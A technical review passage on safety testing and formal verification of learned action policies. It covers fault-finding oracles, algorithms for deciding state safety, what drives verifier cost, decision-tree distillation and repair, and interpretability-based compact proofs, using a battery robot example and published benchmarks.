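A run can fail even when the policy makes no mistake. Jain and colleagues contrast a car that accelerates towards a wall with one that cannot avoid being hit by another object. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, had proposed counting a state as a bug only if some other policy would do better from it. For safety, a bug is therefore a safe state from which the tested policy can fail, and the robot has 20 of these.

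A test oracle is a program that decides whether a state is a bug. Jain and colleagues' oracle searches the model for another policy that avoids failure from the given state. Kang and colleagues had no such model for city driving, so they used a less demanding check, counting a crash as a bug only if a second, more reliable policy completed the task from the same start. The second policy's success shows that the crash was avoidable, but the check misses any avoidable crash that the second policy also fails to avoid.

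To know which decision to change, we need to find the fault, the decision that leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. Knowing that a state is a bug isn't enough, because if a car turns a corner and hits a wall 27 steps later, every state in between may be a bug. Jain and colleagues find the fault by working backwards along the failing run, and they store what they learn about each state so that later checks can reuse it.

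In the robot's run from (6,9), this leads back to the fault already identified, the move right at (7,8). The run contains two bugs, (6,9) and (7,8), but only one fault.

### How much would have to change?

Jain and colleagues also ask whether a policy could avoid failure while differing from the original at most r times on any run. If r = 1 is enough, changing at most one decision per run would have prevented the failure.

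From (2,9), the robot needs one change, a left turn at (5,6). From (6,9), it needs three, left turns at (7,8), (6,7) and (5,6), after which the original policy takes it home. If it turned left only at (7,8), it would arrive at (6,7), where the original policy moves right again and makes the same kind of mistake. Correcting a single fault on a run may therefore not make the policy safe.

The count covers the whole run, so some bugs have no finite r. For example, if the robot turned back one step too late on every round trip, a safe policy would have to differ from the robot's policy on every trip.

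Limiting the search to policies with at most r changes did not reduce the computation needed to confirm bugs, although it was expected to because it leaves fewer policies to consider. The unrestricted search often confirms a bug quickly by finding a loop in which the policy can stay forever without failing, and the restricted search can't use a loop that contains a change. The restricted search also missed many bugs that needed more than r changes. It was almost always faster at showing that no policy within the limit is safe, but this leaves open whether a policy with more changes would be safe.

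On Jain and colleagues' benchmarks, the unrestricted oracle settled almost all states in a fraction of a second, though some took much longer. They conclude that safety testing can require fairly little computation. They contrast it with testing whether a policy finds an optimal plan, where the oracle would have to solve the same problem that the policy was trained to solve. A safety oracle only has to find a way to avoid failure, whether or not it reaches the goal.

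The search found a fault in 86% of the failing runs, and almost always only one. Any failing run that begins in a safe state must contain a fault, so in the remaining 14%, either the run began in an unsafe state or the search didn't finish.

### What a fault is good for

The usual objection to testing is that it can't show that there are no failures. In Blocksworld, for example, thousands of searches found no failures but may have missed some.

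Jain and colleagues argue for testing because finding a fault shows the developer what to repair, and Schmalz and Jain describe the same use. Neither a failure rate nor a proof attempt that times out gives this information. The robot's policy has eight faults, and turning left in those eight states would make it safe when started from any of the 55 safe states, instead of only 35.

A neural network is harder to repair, because training it to change one decision can alter others. Jain and colleagues leave repair to future work. Kang and colleagues did retrain the walking policy, using whole crashes rather than individual faults. After they retrained it on one fuzzer's crashes, that fuzzer found 41.5% fewer. But on 1,000 random starts, the policy's failure rate rose from 1.6% to 1.9%, and about 15 of those starts were new failures. The rise is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign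 that the policy became safer in general. When they used a different fuzzer's crashes for retraining, the rate fell to 1.3%. A developer therefore has to retest a repaired policy on starts that were not used in the repair.

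## Why are some states much costlier to verify than others?

Similar cases can take very different amounts of time to verify. The search for probability bounds by Vinzent and colleagues took 18 seconds for one four-block policy and 7,553 for another. Those were two different networks, but the cost also varies between states of one system under one policy. It depends on:

- how many states can follow
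- how soon the verifier finds a failure, or a cycle that can repeat forever without one
- how close the state is to a point where the policy changes its action
- how close the true probability of failure is to the limit in question

Most published timings are for whole policies or whole requirements. Timings for individual states are rarer and come mainly from research on finding failures and safe cycles.

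### How many states follow

When a program checks a policy by listing the states reachable from a start state, the amount of work depends on how many states it lists. From (4,1), the battery robot fails on its first move, so the list has two states. From (1,9), it goes out to (5,5), returns to the charger with no charge left, recharges and joins its usual round trip. That list has 18 states, the most for any start state.

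The check from (1,9), which covers 18 states, also proves the policy safe from the other 17, since any failure reachable from one of them would also be reachable from (1,9). The work needed to verify a state therefore depends partly on which states the program has already verified.

### Three ways to decide whether a state is safe

Schmalz and Jain instead study whether any safe policy exists from a given state, which a tester needs to know to find faults. They compare three algorithms.

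TarjanSafe, which Jain and colleagues introduced, is a depth-first search, meaning that it follows one course of action as far as it can before trying another. (The name comes from Tarjan's algorithm for finding groups of states that can all reach one another.) It works as follows:

1. If the state is a fail state, or has the label "unsafe" from earlier in the search, report "unsafe".
2. Otherwise, pick an action and examine each of its possible outcomes in the same way.
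3. If an outcome is unsafe, try the next action. If no action is left, label the state "unsafe".
4. If an action's outcomes only lead back to states on the current path, the search has found a cycle without failures. Once it has explored everything in the cycle, it labels the cycle's first state "safe".

In the robot example, the order in which the search tries actions can greatly change how many states it visits. Suppose it starts at (7,8), which is a safe state. If it tries "left" first, it goes straight back to the charger, finds that the robot can push against the wall there forever, and stops after nine states. If it tries "right" first, it goes to (8,7), which is unsafe, and visits 47 states because it has to rule out every continuation from there before it turns back.

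The search from the unsafe state (8,7) visits 36 states in either order, because proving a state unsafe means ruling out both moves at every point. For a safe state, the search can stop at the first safe policy it finds.

Backward propagation starts from the fail states instead. The algorithm adds a state to the unsafe set whenever every action in it can lead to a state already in the set. When it can add no more, all remaining states are safe. For the robot, it starts with the nine fail states and adds the other 36 unsafe ones. For example, it adds (2,1) because "left" leads to (1,0) and "right" to (3,0). This classifies all 100 states at once, but it can be wasteful if only one state matters, since the algorithm has to start from every fail state.

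The third algorithm, iPI (improved policy iteration), starts with a preferred action in each state and changes as little as possible:

1. Follow the preferred actions from the start state, exploring each state at most once.
2. If an action can lead to a state known to be unsafe, switch to the next action. If none is left, mark the state as unsafe.
3. Stop if the start state is now marked, or if the pass met no unsafe states. Otherwise keep the marks and begin a new pass.

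More than one pass may be necessary because a pass can accept a state too early. Suppose the start state has one action leading to A and another leading to B. The only action in A leads either to B or to failure, and the only action in B leads back to A. The first pass goes to A and then to B, and provisionally accepts B because it leads only to A, which the pass has already visited. It then finds the possible failure from A, marks A as unsafe, returns to the start and switches to the action leading to B. Only the second pass finds that B leads to an unsafe state.

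Every inconclusive pass marks at least one new state, so there can't be more passes than states. The table compares the three algorithms. The best cases assume that the start state is safe.

| Algorithm | Best case grows with | Worst case grows with |
|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | States in the smallest safe policy | An exponential function of the number of states |
| Backward propagation | Number of fail states | Number of transitions |
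| iPI | States in the smallest safe policy | Number of transitions times number of states |

### Few states, many paths

TarjanSafe's worst case occurs in a state space with a first state, d layers of two states each, and a last state. Every state has one action, which can lead to either state in the next layer. From the last state, the action leads back to the first. No failure is possible, so every state is safe.

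With d layers, this system has 2d + 2 states but 2ᵈ paths from the first state to the last. TarjanSafe can't label any state "safe" until it has explored the whole cycle. When it reaches a state a second time by a different path, that state still has no label, so TarjanSafe explores everything after it again. With five layers, it follows 32 paths through 12 states. With 40 layers, there are 82 states but about a trillion paths.

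The other two algorithms verify this system easily, so a state that takes a lot of computation with one algorithm can take very little with another. iPI visits each of the 82 states once, finds nothing unsafe and stops. Backward propagation stops immediately because there are no fail states to start from.

### Large problems that take less than a second

Schmalz and Jain tested the algorithms on states from runs of learned policies, giving each algorithm 15 minutes and 12 GB of memory. Most of the problems were larger versions of those that Jain and colleagues had used for testing, with up to 80 variables. iPI decided almost all of them within a second.

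The search was this fast because it could skip nearly all of the state space. Safe states often had a cycle nearby in which a policy could stay forever, and for unsafe states the search could prove that failure was unavoidable without looking far ahead.

Backward propagation has the best worst case of the algorithms, but it was the only one Schmalz and Jain could not use. It ran out of memory while listing the fail states, before its first step. They also tried storing sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which represent a set compactly as a graph of yes-or-no questions. The diagrams could hold the fail states, but they grew too large for memory after a few backward steps.

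TarjanSafe did about as well as iPI on the older problems, so Schmalz and Jain added a problem that resembles the layered system. In their version of Flappy Bird, a bird moves up or down to avoid obstacles, and each move may also carry it forward. When it reaches the right edge, it starts again on the left. For safe states, iPI scaled exponentially better than TarjanSafe. For unsafe states, there was no significant difference, because TarjanSafe could prove them unsafe without going through all the paths.

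Safe states aren't necessarily harder to verify than unsafe ones. In the earlier experiments by Jain and colleagues, TarjanSafe's hardest cases were proofs that a state was unsafe, and an algorithm from probabilistic planning was faster on those.

In the experiments, starting iPI from the learned policy's own choices did little to shorten its running time, even though those choices are often nearly safe. iPI reached an answer quickly with every action order tested, and the default order was fastest because it needed no sorting.

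These timings are the most direct evidence available because they are for individual states. But they measure how long it takes to decide whether *some* policy is safe, which doesn't require any proof about the learned network. They don't show how the time needed to verify the learned policy varies from state to state.

### States near a change of action

A proof about many states at once also has to establish what the network does across a region of inputs. The usual method is branch and bound, which splits the region into smaller pieces whenever the bounds on the outputs are too loose to determine whether the property holds. According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), the process ends when the verifier proves every piece, finds a counterexample in one of them, or runs out of time. Trying the pieces most likely to contain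 a counterexample first can therefore save a lot of time if there is one, but otherwise the verifier still has to prove every piece.

A true limit on a network's output can take more pieces to prove the closer it is to the network's actual maximum. The network from the first section that computes the larger of two numbers is an example. Its inputs range from 0 to 1, so its output never exceeds 1. If we cut the range of x₂ into k equal strips and bound each term separately, the upper bound in every strip is 1 + 1/k. Proving the limit of 1.5 took two strips, but 1.1 takes ten and 1.01 takes a hundred. A limit of exactly 1 also holds, but no number of strips will prove it. A limit of 0.99 is false, and a single input, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, refutes it.

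What the verifier splits also matters. It can split on whether the first ReLU is active or inactive instead of cutting the inputs into strips. If that ReLU is active, the output equals x₁, and if it is inactive, the output equals x₂. Neither can exceed 1, so two pieces are enough to prove the exact limit. Many verifiers split this way, choosing among the unstable ReLUs, those that can be either active or inactive within the region.

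A policy's margin is the difference between the scores of its two best actions, and it shrinks to zero at a boundary between actions. Away from the charger, the robot's network scores "right" at its charge, b, and "left" at 5.5. For charges from 6 to 9, the bounds show at once that the robot always goes right. A region with charges from 4 to 7 crosses the boundary. If the requirement is that the robot always turns left there, one state with b = 6 refutes it. But if the verifier has to find the action in every state, it must split the region at the boundary. The robot needs only one split, but a large network can have a long, irregular boundary that requires many. Over discrete variables, the splitting has to end, at the latest when each piece contains a single state.

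Several experiments fit this account, although none isolates the effect completely:

- *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) tests whether small input changes can alter a network's decision, but only for inputs where the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. On an aircraft benchmark, the proof took 182 seconds with a threshold of 0.99 and 6,742 seconds with 0.7. With 0.6 it timed out.
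- *FocusBranch* (2026) tests whether an image classifier's answer can change when somebody alters a few pixels. The method verified 99.8% of cases for three pixels, 98.8% for four and 86.6% for five.
- Marzari and colleagues report times for mapping all the inputs on which a collision-avoidance network makes a forbidden choice. An exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found 90.8% of the region in 12.8 seconds. The missing part presumably lies along the edges.

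In the first two experiments, the harder settings include inputs nearer to a boundary, but they also include more inputs overall. In the third, the two methods may differ in speed for other reasons.

Verifiers can become less reliable as well as slower near a decision boundary. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) computed how far some inputs were from the nearest change of decision, then gave verifiers a region that stopped just short of it. When the region extended to 99.9% of that distance, several verifiers wrongly reported a violation, mainly because of numerical tolerances.

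They also found sources of difficulty other than closeness, including loose initial bounds and the number of inputs that affect the decision. Which cases are hard also depends on the verifier. On 14 cases designed to confuse verifiers that treat neurons separately, PyRAT solved all of them and Marabou solved two. On 30 image-classification cases, Marabou solved 20 and PyRAT solved eight.

### Network size is a poor guide

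A larger network is not always slower to verify. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives the average time to verify a region around one image for each of five networks that recognise handwritten digits.

| ReLUs in the network | Unstable ReLUs, on average | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| 500 | 298 | 312 s |
| 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
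| 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |

The two networks with 4,804 ReLUs have the same architecture, but one took almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. The slowest network has only 500 ReLUs, but more than half were unstable, and the solver could not rule out any of the wrong answers at the start. These are averages for whole networks, but the same reasoning applies to individual states, because the number of unstable ReLUs depends on the region as well as the network.

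The cost of verification also depends on the requirement being checked. In *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019), the search went less than one split deep on average for one requirement and about 14 deep for another. Fourteen levels of splitting can produce more than 16,000 pieces.

### Comparisons of verifiers

The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares tools on one requirement for ACAS Xu and on policies for other tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. Many tools took similar times on ACAS Xu. On the other policies, tools that compute bounds became faster than exact solvers as the number of cases grew, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled especially well. The charts show total time over all cases, which can help readers choose a tool but doesn't show how verification time varies between regions of states.

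α,β-CROWN also came first among 13 tools in the latest annual competition, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition gives no points for speed within the time limit, so its ranking reflects how many cases each tool can solve.

*Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) gives more detailed timings for three verifiers, run on regions around individual images with a limit of ten minutes each. On one benchmark of 500 cases, α,β-CROWN solved 193 and spent about 51 of its 52 hours of computing time on the 307 it failed to solve. The verifiers solved most of the solvable cases on this benchmark within ten seconds, and only 11 to 15 after that.

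Running times don't always divide so sharply. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports running times, capped at 15 minutes, for verifiers that analyse neural networks as program code. Correct answers were spread fairly evenly over the 15 minutes, so stopping early would have lost many of them.

### States near the limit on risk

Checking whether the probability of failure stays below a limit takes more work when the true probability is close to that limit. Suppose the robot slips with probability 0.1 and the limit is 0.2. Its risk is 0.1 from (1,1) and 0.19 from (2,2), so both states meet the limit. If a tester estimates the risk by sampling, the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the risk and the limit. The gap is 0.1 for (1,1) and 0.01 for (2,2), so (2,2) takes more than a hundred times as many runs. If the limit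 were exactly 0.19, no amount of sampling could establish whether (2,2) meets it.

Proofs have a similar problem, because they usually begin with a loose bound and tighten it. In the simplified aircraft study by Katz, Julian and colleagues, proving a limit of 0.03 took about eleven times as long as proving a limit of 0.4.

Showing that a policy breaks a limit is also harder when the policy barely exceeds it, because the verifier has to collect more failing paths. From (2,2), one failing path is enough to show that the policy breaks a limit of 0.05, but a limit of 0.15 takes two.

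### Can the cost be known beforehand?

According to Kaulen and colleagues, nobody can yet predict whether a verifier will settle a given case within its time limit, because nobody knows what makes some cases harder than others. Worst-case formulas don't help, because the maximum they give for a large system is far too high.

Predictions become much more accurate once the verifier is running. Kaulen and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict, every ten seconds, whether a case would finish in time, and stopped the run if the model predicted a timeout with at least 99% confidence. On average, this stopped 84% of the runs that would have timed out and 5% of the solvable cases that had lasted more than ten seconds. It cut total computing time by 64% and lost few solved cases, which helps when limited computing time has to cover many states.

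The model used some facts available at the start, such as the gap between the two highest scores and the number of unstable ReLUs. The most useful inputs were generally measures of progress, such as how many pieces the verifier had created and how many it had settled. The number of unstable ReLUs contributed little, perhaps because the verifier could not have split on all of them in ten minutes.

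Predicting the exact running time was less successful. After ten seconds, the model could rank cases by difficulty almost perfectly on two benchmarks for α,β-CROWN, but it predicted poorly on others. Kaulen and colleagues judged that the method did not generalise well enough for practical use.

Earlier verification of similar cases can help predict how long a new case will take and reduce that time. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) uses the times of previous verification steps to predict how long the next one will take. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, reuse the solver's search tree from one case when they start on another. This reduced the time in most of their experiments and solved some cases that had timed out when started from scratch. Their solver allows this reuse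 but may be slower than the best ones, so the gains could differ for leading verifiers.

The predictor by Kaulen and colleagues was trained on hundreds of cases with the same network and verifier, so a new policy would need its own set of timings before the predictor could be used. They tested it only on image classifiers and single decisions. The time needed for a proof about whole runs also depends on other factors, such as the number of refinement rounds, which those tests did not cover.

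## Does understanding or simplifying a policy make verification cheaper?

A verifier spends much of its time working out which action a network chooses across a set of states. Developers can avoid some of this work by using a policy that is easier to analyse, such as a decision tree, or they can keep the network and use an understanding of how it works to shorten the proof. Researchers have used trees to prove safety over whole runs, but the main experiment with the second approach proved only the average accuracy of single answers.

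### Decision trees

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests, each of which compares one variable with a fixed number. The battery robot's policy needs only two tests:

- If p < 1, move right.
- Otherwise, if b < 6, move left.
- Otherwise, move right.

Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which gives the action. The tests along the path set a range for each variable, so the states that end in the same leaf form a box in which the policy always chooses the same action. The robot's three boxes contain 10, 54 and 36 states.

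This makes the solver's query much easier. To find where the robot moves right, the solver can look up the tree's two boxes with that action instead of reasoning about the network's ReLUs. To follow a set of states through one step, a verifier cuts the set at the edges of the boxes and applies a single action to each piece.

A complicated policy may need a very large tree, so developers often use an ensemble of smaller ones. Each tree gives every action a score, and the policy picks the action with the highest total. For the robot, one tree could add 2 to "right" if p < 1, while another adds 1 to "left" if b < 6 and 1 to "right" otherwise. The policy then always picks "right" at the charger, and elsewhere it picks "left" if the charge is below 6 and "right" otherwise.

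An ensemble's choice depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. Twenty trees with 16 leaves each have about 10²⁴ combinations, although many match no state. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) points out that verifying an ensemble is NP-complete, like the query about a ReLU network. Worst-case theory therefore doesn't explain why ensembles should take less computation to verify, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

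### Encoding an ensemble for a solver

Veritas, a solver by Devos and colleagues, treats the query as an optimisation problem. To find out whether the policy ever chooses "right" in a given box, it searches for the state that maximises the score of "right" minus the highest other score. If this difference is positive, the policy chooses "right" in that state. Veritas narrows the box until it overlaps only one leaf in each tree. If it has to stop early, it still gives upper and lower bounds on the maximum difference.

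*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* uses Veritas for the queries that Marabou answers for networks. Veritas only accepts a range for each variable, but these queries also contain constraints such as p + b ≤ 10. For each pair of values that breaks such a constraint, the researchers add a tree that subtracts so much from the score of "right" that "right" can't win. For the robot, 36 pairs break the constraint, so they add 36 trees. With extra inputs for the next state, the same technique can express b′ = b − 1.

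The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a constraint, so the technique suits only constraints with few variables. Even so, Veritas was at least ten times faster than two general-purpose solvers on all but the smallest problems.

### How much time trees save

The researchers trained each ensemble to imitate one of the Blocksworld networks from the earlier experiments. Schubert and Höller later reran the verification of these ensembles in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*. The table compares their predicate abstraction times with the 2023 times for networks with 64 neurons per layer. Boosting trains each tree to correct the errors of the previous ones, while a random forest trains its trees separately.

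| Problem | Network | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 82 s | 6 s | 3 s |
| 6 blocks | 1.6 h | 58 s | 19 s |
| 8 blocks | no result | 3.4 h | no result |
| 4 blocks, with costs | 7.0 h | 7 s | 4 s |
| 6 blocks, with costs | no result | 53 min | 35 min |
| 8 blocks, with costs | no result | no result | no result |

Every run had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, and none used the filter against impossible actions. The computers may have differed, but that is very unlikely to explain the drop from seven hours to seven seconds. With eight blocks, however, even the ensembles mostly ran out of time or memory.

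Predicate abstraction settled 26 of the 30 ensembles in the rerun, and Schubert and Höller's own method settled 27. Their method searches forward from the start states and stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams. At each step, it computes the policy's choices only for the states it has just reached. This cut the time for six blocks with costs to 138 seconds for the boosted trees and 12 seconds for the random forest. Across all methods tried, 28 of the 30 ensembles are safe, one fails, and one remains unsettled. The share of safe policies is high partly because the researchers had already discarded ensembles that failed in simulation.

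On most problems, the ensembles chose the same action as their network in nearly every sampled state and reached the goal about as often, but good ensembles were sometimes hard to train for the Beluga logistics problem. The researchers left out the 8-puzzle because they couldn't train a good policy of either kind. They also report that the 8-puzzle networks from the earlier experiments never reached the goal, so the safety proofs for that puzzle covered policies that couldn't solve it.

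### A proof about the copy doesn't cover the network

Distillation means training a simpler policy to imitate a network. An early example for verification is *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), which introduced VIPER, a method for distilling networks into decision trees. It verified a tree for a toy version of Pong by finding an invariant. For balancing a pole on a cart, the proof relied on several approximations and covered only the first ten steps.

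A ten-step check turned out to be too short. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, trained new trees with VIPER and selected three with almost perfect average scores. All three passed the ten-step check, but the researchers could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps and found real failures for two. One of these failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled start states, so a tester would need about 25 million random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail.

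A complete proof that a tree is safe does not show that the network it imitates is safe. Suppose a copy of the robot's policy turns back when the charge drops below 7, while the original waits until it drops below 6. The two choose the same action in 91 of the 100 states. Starting from (2,9), the copy is provably safe because it turns back at (5,6) and gets home with one unit left, but the original runs out of charge.

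Experiments have also shown distilled policies behaving differently from the networks they imitate. In the tree-ensemble study, a network steered a small robot into a wall, while the ensembles trained to imitate it turned the robot away at the last step, though nothing in their training had encouraged this. Distillation therefore provides a guarantee only if the developer deploys the tree and uses the network just for training.

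### Faster verdicts are not always better policies

Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues tried another simple form of policy in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*. Their networks use "and" and "or" to combine yes-or-no facts about the state, such as "x = 3", then use the results to score the actions. They trained these networks to imitate ordinary neural networks on 26 problems and allowed 24 hours for each verification.

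| Policy | Proved safe | Shown to fail | No result | Runs reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 4 | 1 | 21 | 83% |
| Copy trained on the network's choices | 1 | 11 | 14 | 82% |
| Copy trained on the network's scores | 4 | 12 | 10 | 57% |

Verifying the copies was much faster than verifying the originals, in one case taking 43 seconds instead of over six hours. But most of the additional verdicts were failures, and the copies trained on scores were much worse at reaching the goal. One of those copies was proved safe on a problem where its original can fail, which is another reason not to apply a copy's verdict to the original.

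### Repairing a tree

A simple policy may also be easier to repair after a failed verification. In a tree ensemble, each state uses only one leaf per tree, so a repair only has to change the scores in those leaves. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues search for failing runs, identify the faulty decisions in them, and use a solver to find the smallest score changes that alter all of those decisions. If the existing leaves can't separate the faulty states well enough, they add a tree.

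Six of the repaired policies passed full safety verification. On the smallest Beluga problem, the original policy could fail from every start state and reached the goal in 85% of runs. After repair, it was proved safe and always reached the goal. Verification ran out of time for many of the other policies, although their failure rates had dropped.

Repairs can also make a policy less useful. All eight of the robot's faults are in the leaf where p ≥ 1 and b ≥ 6. Changing that leaf's action to "left" would fix them all, but a robot that started at the charger would never get past position 1. In a Blocksworld problem with eight blocks, a repair removed the failures that the researchers had measured, but the share of runs reaching the goal fell from 92% to 37% because the policy started going in cycles.

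König and colleagues use failed proofs to guide further training. Their verifier finds a region from which the policy may fail, and half of the new training runs start there. For a car that must reach the top of a hill within 200 steps, this produced a verified policy in 53 of 60 attempts, compared with 46 without this method. For balancing a pole on a cart, it raised the average number of steps proved safe from 64 to at least 93. No policy was proved safe for the full 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average score also fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

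### Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, what steps it uses to compute its answers. The sepsis study used explanations to interpret a policy that Storm had already checked. In Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, the explanation helps to build the proof itself. (This is Jason Gross, not the Gross who developed COOL-MC.)

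The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and a different random seed. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. Each model received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. On average, the models answered 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs correctly.

The researchers examined the models' parameters and found that the models use two steps. A model first gives each number a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, so the largest number usually dominates. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights.

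Gross and colleagues set out to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy. Each proof consists of a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model of this type, followed by the calculation itself on one model's weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation. They tried 102 proof strategies, and the table shows four of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 models.

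| What the proof checks | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Combinations of two numbers, with a correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Combinations of two numbers, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof with three numbers relies on how the model mixes its inputs. For example, in the input 3, 20, 11, 7, the largest number is 20 and the last is 7. The proof checks inputs that contain only 20, 7 and 3, and others that contain only 20, 7 and 11. If the model answers all of these correctly, it must also answer the original correctly, because its output on the original is a mixture of its outputs on the simpler inputs. This takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every input. The reduction would be larger for longer lists, because each additional number multiplies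 the number of possible inputs by 64.

The proof can work with two numbers at a time only if it considers parts of the model separately and assumes the worst case for each. This ignores the connections between the parts, which is also why the bounds were loose for the network that computes the larger of two numbers. The correction restores some of the lost information. If one part has a predictable average effect, the proof adds that average to another part before finding the worst case. This doubled the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

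The model's actual error rate is below 0.1%. The accuracy bound is only 70.2% because the proof counts an input as wrong whenever it can't confirm the answer.

### Why small unexplained errors add up

No explanation accounts for every number in a network. The unexplained parts may look like noise and have little effect in practice, but a proof has to assume they combine in the most harmful way. Suppose 100 unexplained parts can each shift a score by 0.01 in either direction. If their directions are random and independent, the total shift will typically be about 0.1. In the worst case, they all shift the score in the same direction, for a total of 1.

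The problem gets worse when simplified matrices (tables of numbers) are multiplied together. The models calculate their weights by multiplying several matrices, each of which has a simple main pattern plus a small remainder. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error in the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices first, but that made the proof longer.

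Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, which would be a serious obstacle for deeper networks. They suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. These estimates might be useful for larger networks, but they would not be proofs.

The tightness of a bound can also help judge an explanation. For proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds when the model more closely matched its simplified description. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss a case in which two research teams explained the same model in incompatible ways that both seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they take into account many of the qualities of a good explanation.

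### From average accuracy to safe runs

These proofs are about average accuracy on a single-step task where every input is equally likely. As the taxi networks showed, safety over a run depends on where the mistakes are as well as how many there are. For example, a proof that the robot's policy has no fault in 92 of its 100 states wouldn't show whether the policy is safe when the robot starts at (0,9).

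Understanding a policy could still help prove it safe by suggesting an invariant, just as knowing when the robot turns back suggested one. If researchers could extract a similar fact from a trained network, a verifier could check whether it leads to a valid invariant. Gross and colleagues did not attempt this, and their models lacked some standard components of larger transformers. Using their method to prove safety over long runs would therefore require extending it to larger networks and to a different kind of claim.

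## Which states should a guarantee cover?

A proof of safety covers a particular set of states, which somebody has to choose. A larger set gives a stronger guarantee, but it usually takes longer to check and is more likely to include a state from which the policy fails. The table shows whether the battery robot's policy is safe from every state in each of five sets, assuming that the robot's moves never slip.

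| Set | States | Is the policy safe from all of them? |
|---|---|---|
| Every state | 100 | No, nine are fail states |
| Every safe state | 55 | No, it fails from 20 of them |
| Every state with a full battery | 10 | No, it fails from eight of them |
| Every state in the invariant found earlier | 35 | Yes |
| The start state (0,9) | 1 | Yes, after checking nine states |

The strongest possible guarantee is that a policy is safe from every safe state. The 35 states in the invariant are the largest set from which the robot's policy is safe, but a developer can't know that set before analysing the policy.

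A guarantee for a start condition also covers every state reachable from it, so the developer chooses which states to cover by choosing the start condition. A narrow start condition makes the proof easier, but the guarantee for (0,9) doesn't apply if somebody fully charges the robot and puts it down at position 6.

Developers can also cover the states that the policy is likely to visit, or those where a failure would do the most harm. The first choice requires probabilities and the second requires a measure of harm, and a yes-or-no model includes neither. The robot's model, for example, treats all nine fail states alike, even if position 4 is in front of a fire exit.

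### What solved games show about narrow coverage

Researchers who study board games call a game weakly solved if they know the result of perfect play from the start and a strategy that achieves it. They call it strongly solved if they know the result of perfect play from every position that can arise. The strategy corresponds to a policy, and the opponent's moves to outcomes that the policy can't control. A weak solution is therefore like a guarantee for one start state, while a strong solution is like knowing the best achievable result from every state.

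Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and their program can't lose from the starting position. They worked from both ends of the game:

1. Working backwards from the end, they computed the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all.
2. Working forwards from the start, they searched until each line of play reached one of those positions. This took roughly 10¹⁴ steps. Players must capture when they can, so games soon get down to ten pieces.

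Together, the two parts involved less than a millionth of all positions. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that even with excellent compression, a table of every position would take about 10¹⁸ bytes, an impractical amount. According to IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved*, Schaeffer thought a strong solution would have taken decades.

Most of the reduction comes from the program's own moves. The proof has to cover every move the opponent could make, but only one reply to each. If each player has ten moves to choose from and a game lasts 20 turns, there are 10²⁰ possible games, but the program's strategy allows only 10¹⁰ of them. A verifier reduces its work in the same way when it follows only the actions that a policy chooses.

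However, a weak solution may not take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues note that their proof doesn't necessarily show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) defines an intermediate level, which requires the exact result in every position that can arise when one player follows a fixed optimal strategy and the other plays anything. It also requires the best move whenever it is the turn of the player following the strategy. The table shows how many positions each level involves.

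| Game | Weak solution | Intermediate level | Every position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello on a six-by-six board | 1.3 billion | 43 billion | Far more than 4.5 trillion |
| Connect Four | 96 million | 499 million | 4.5 trillion |

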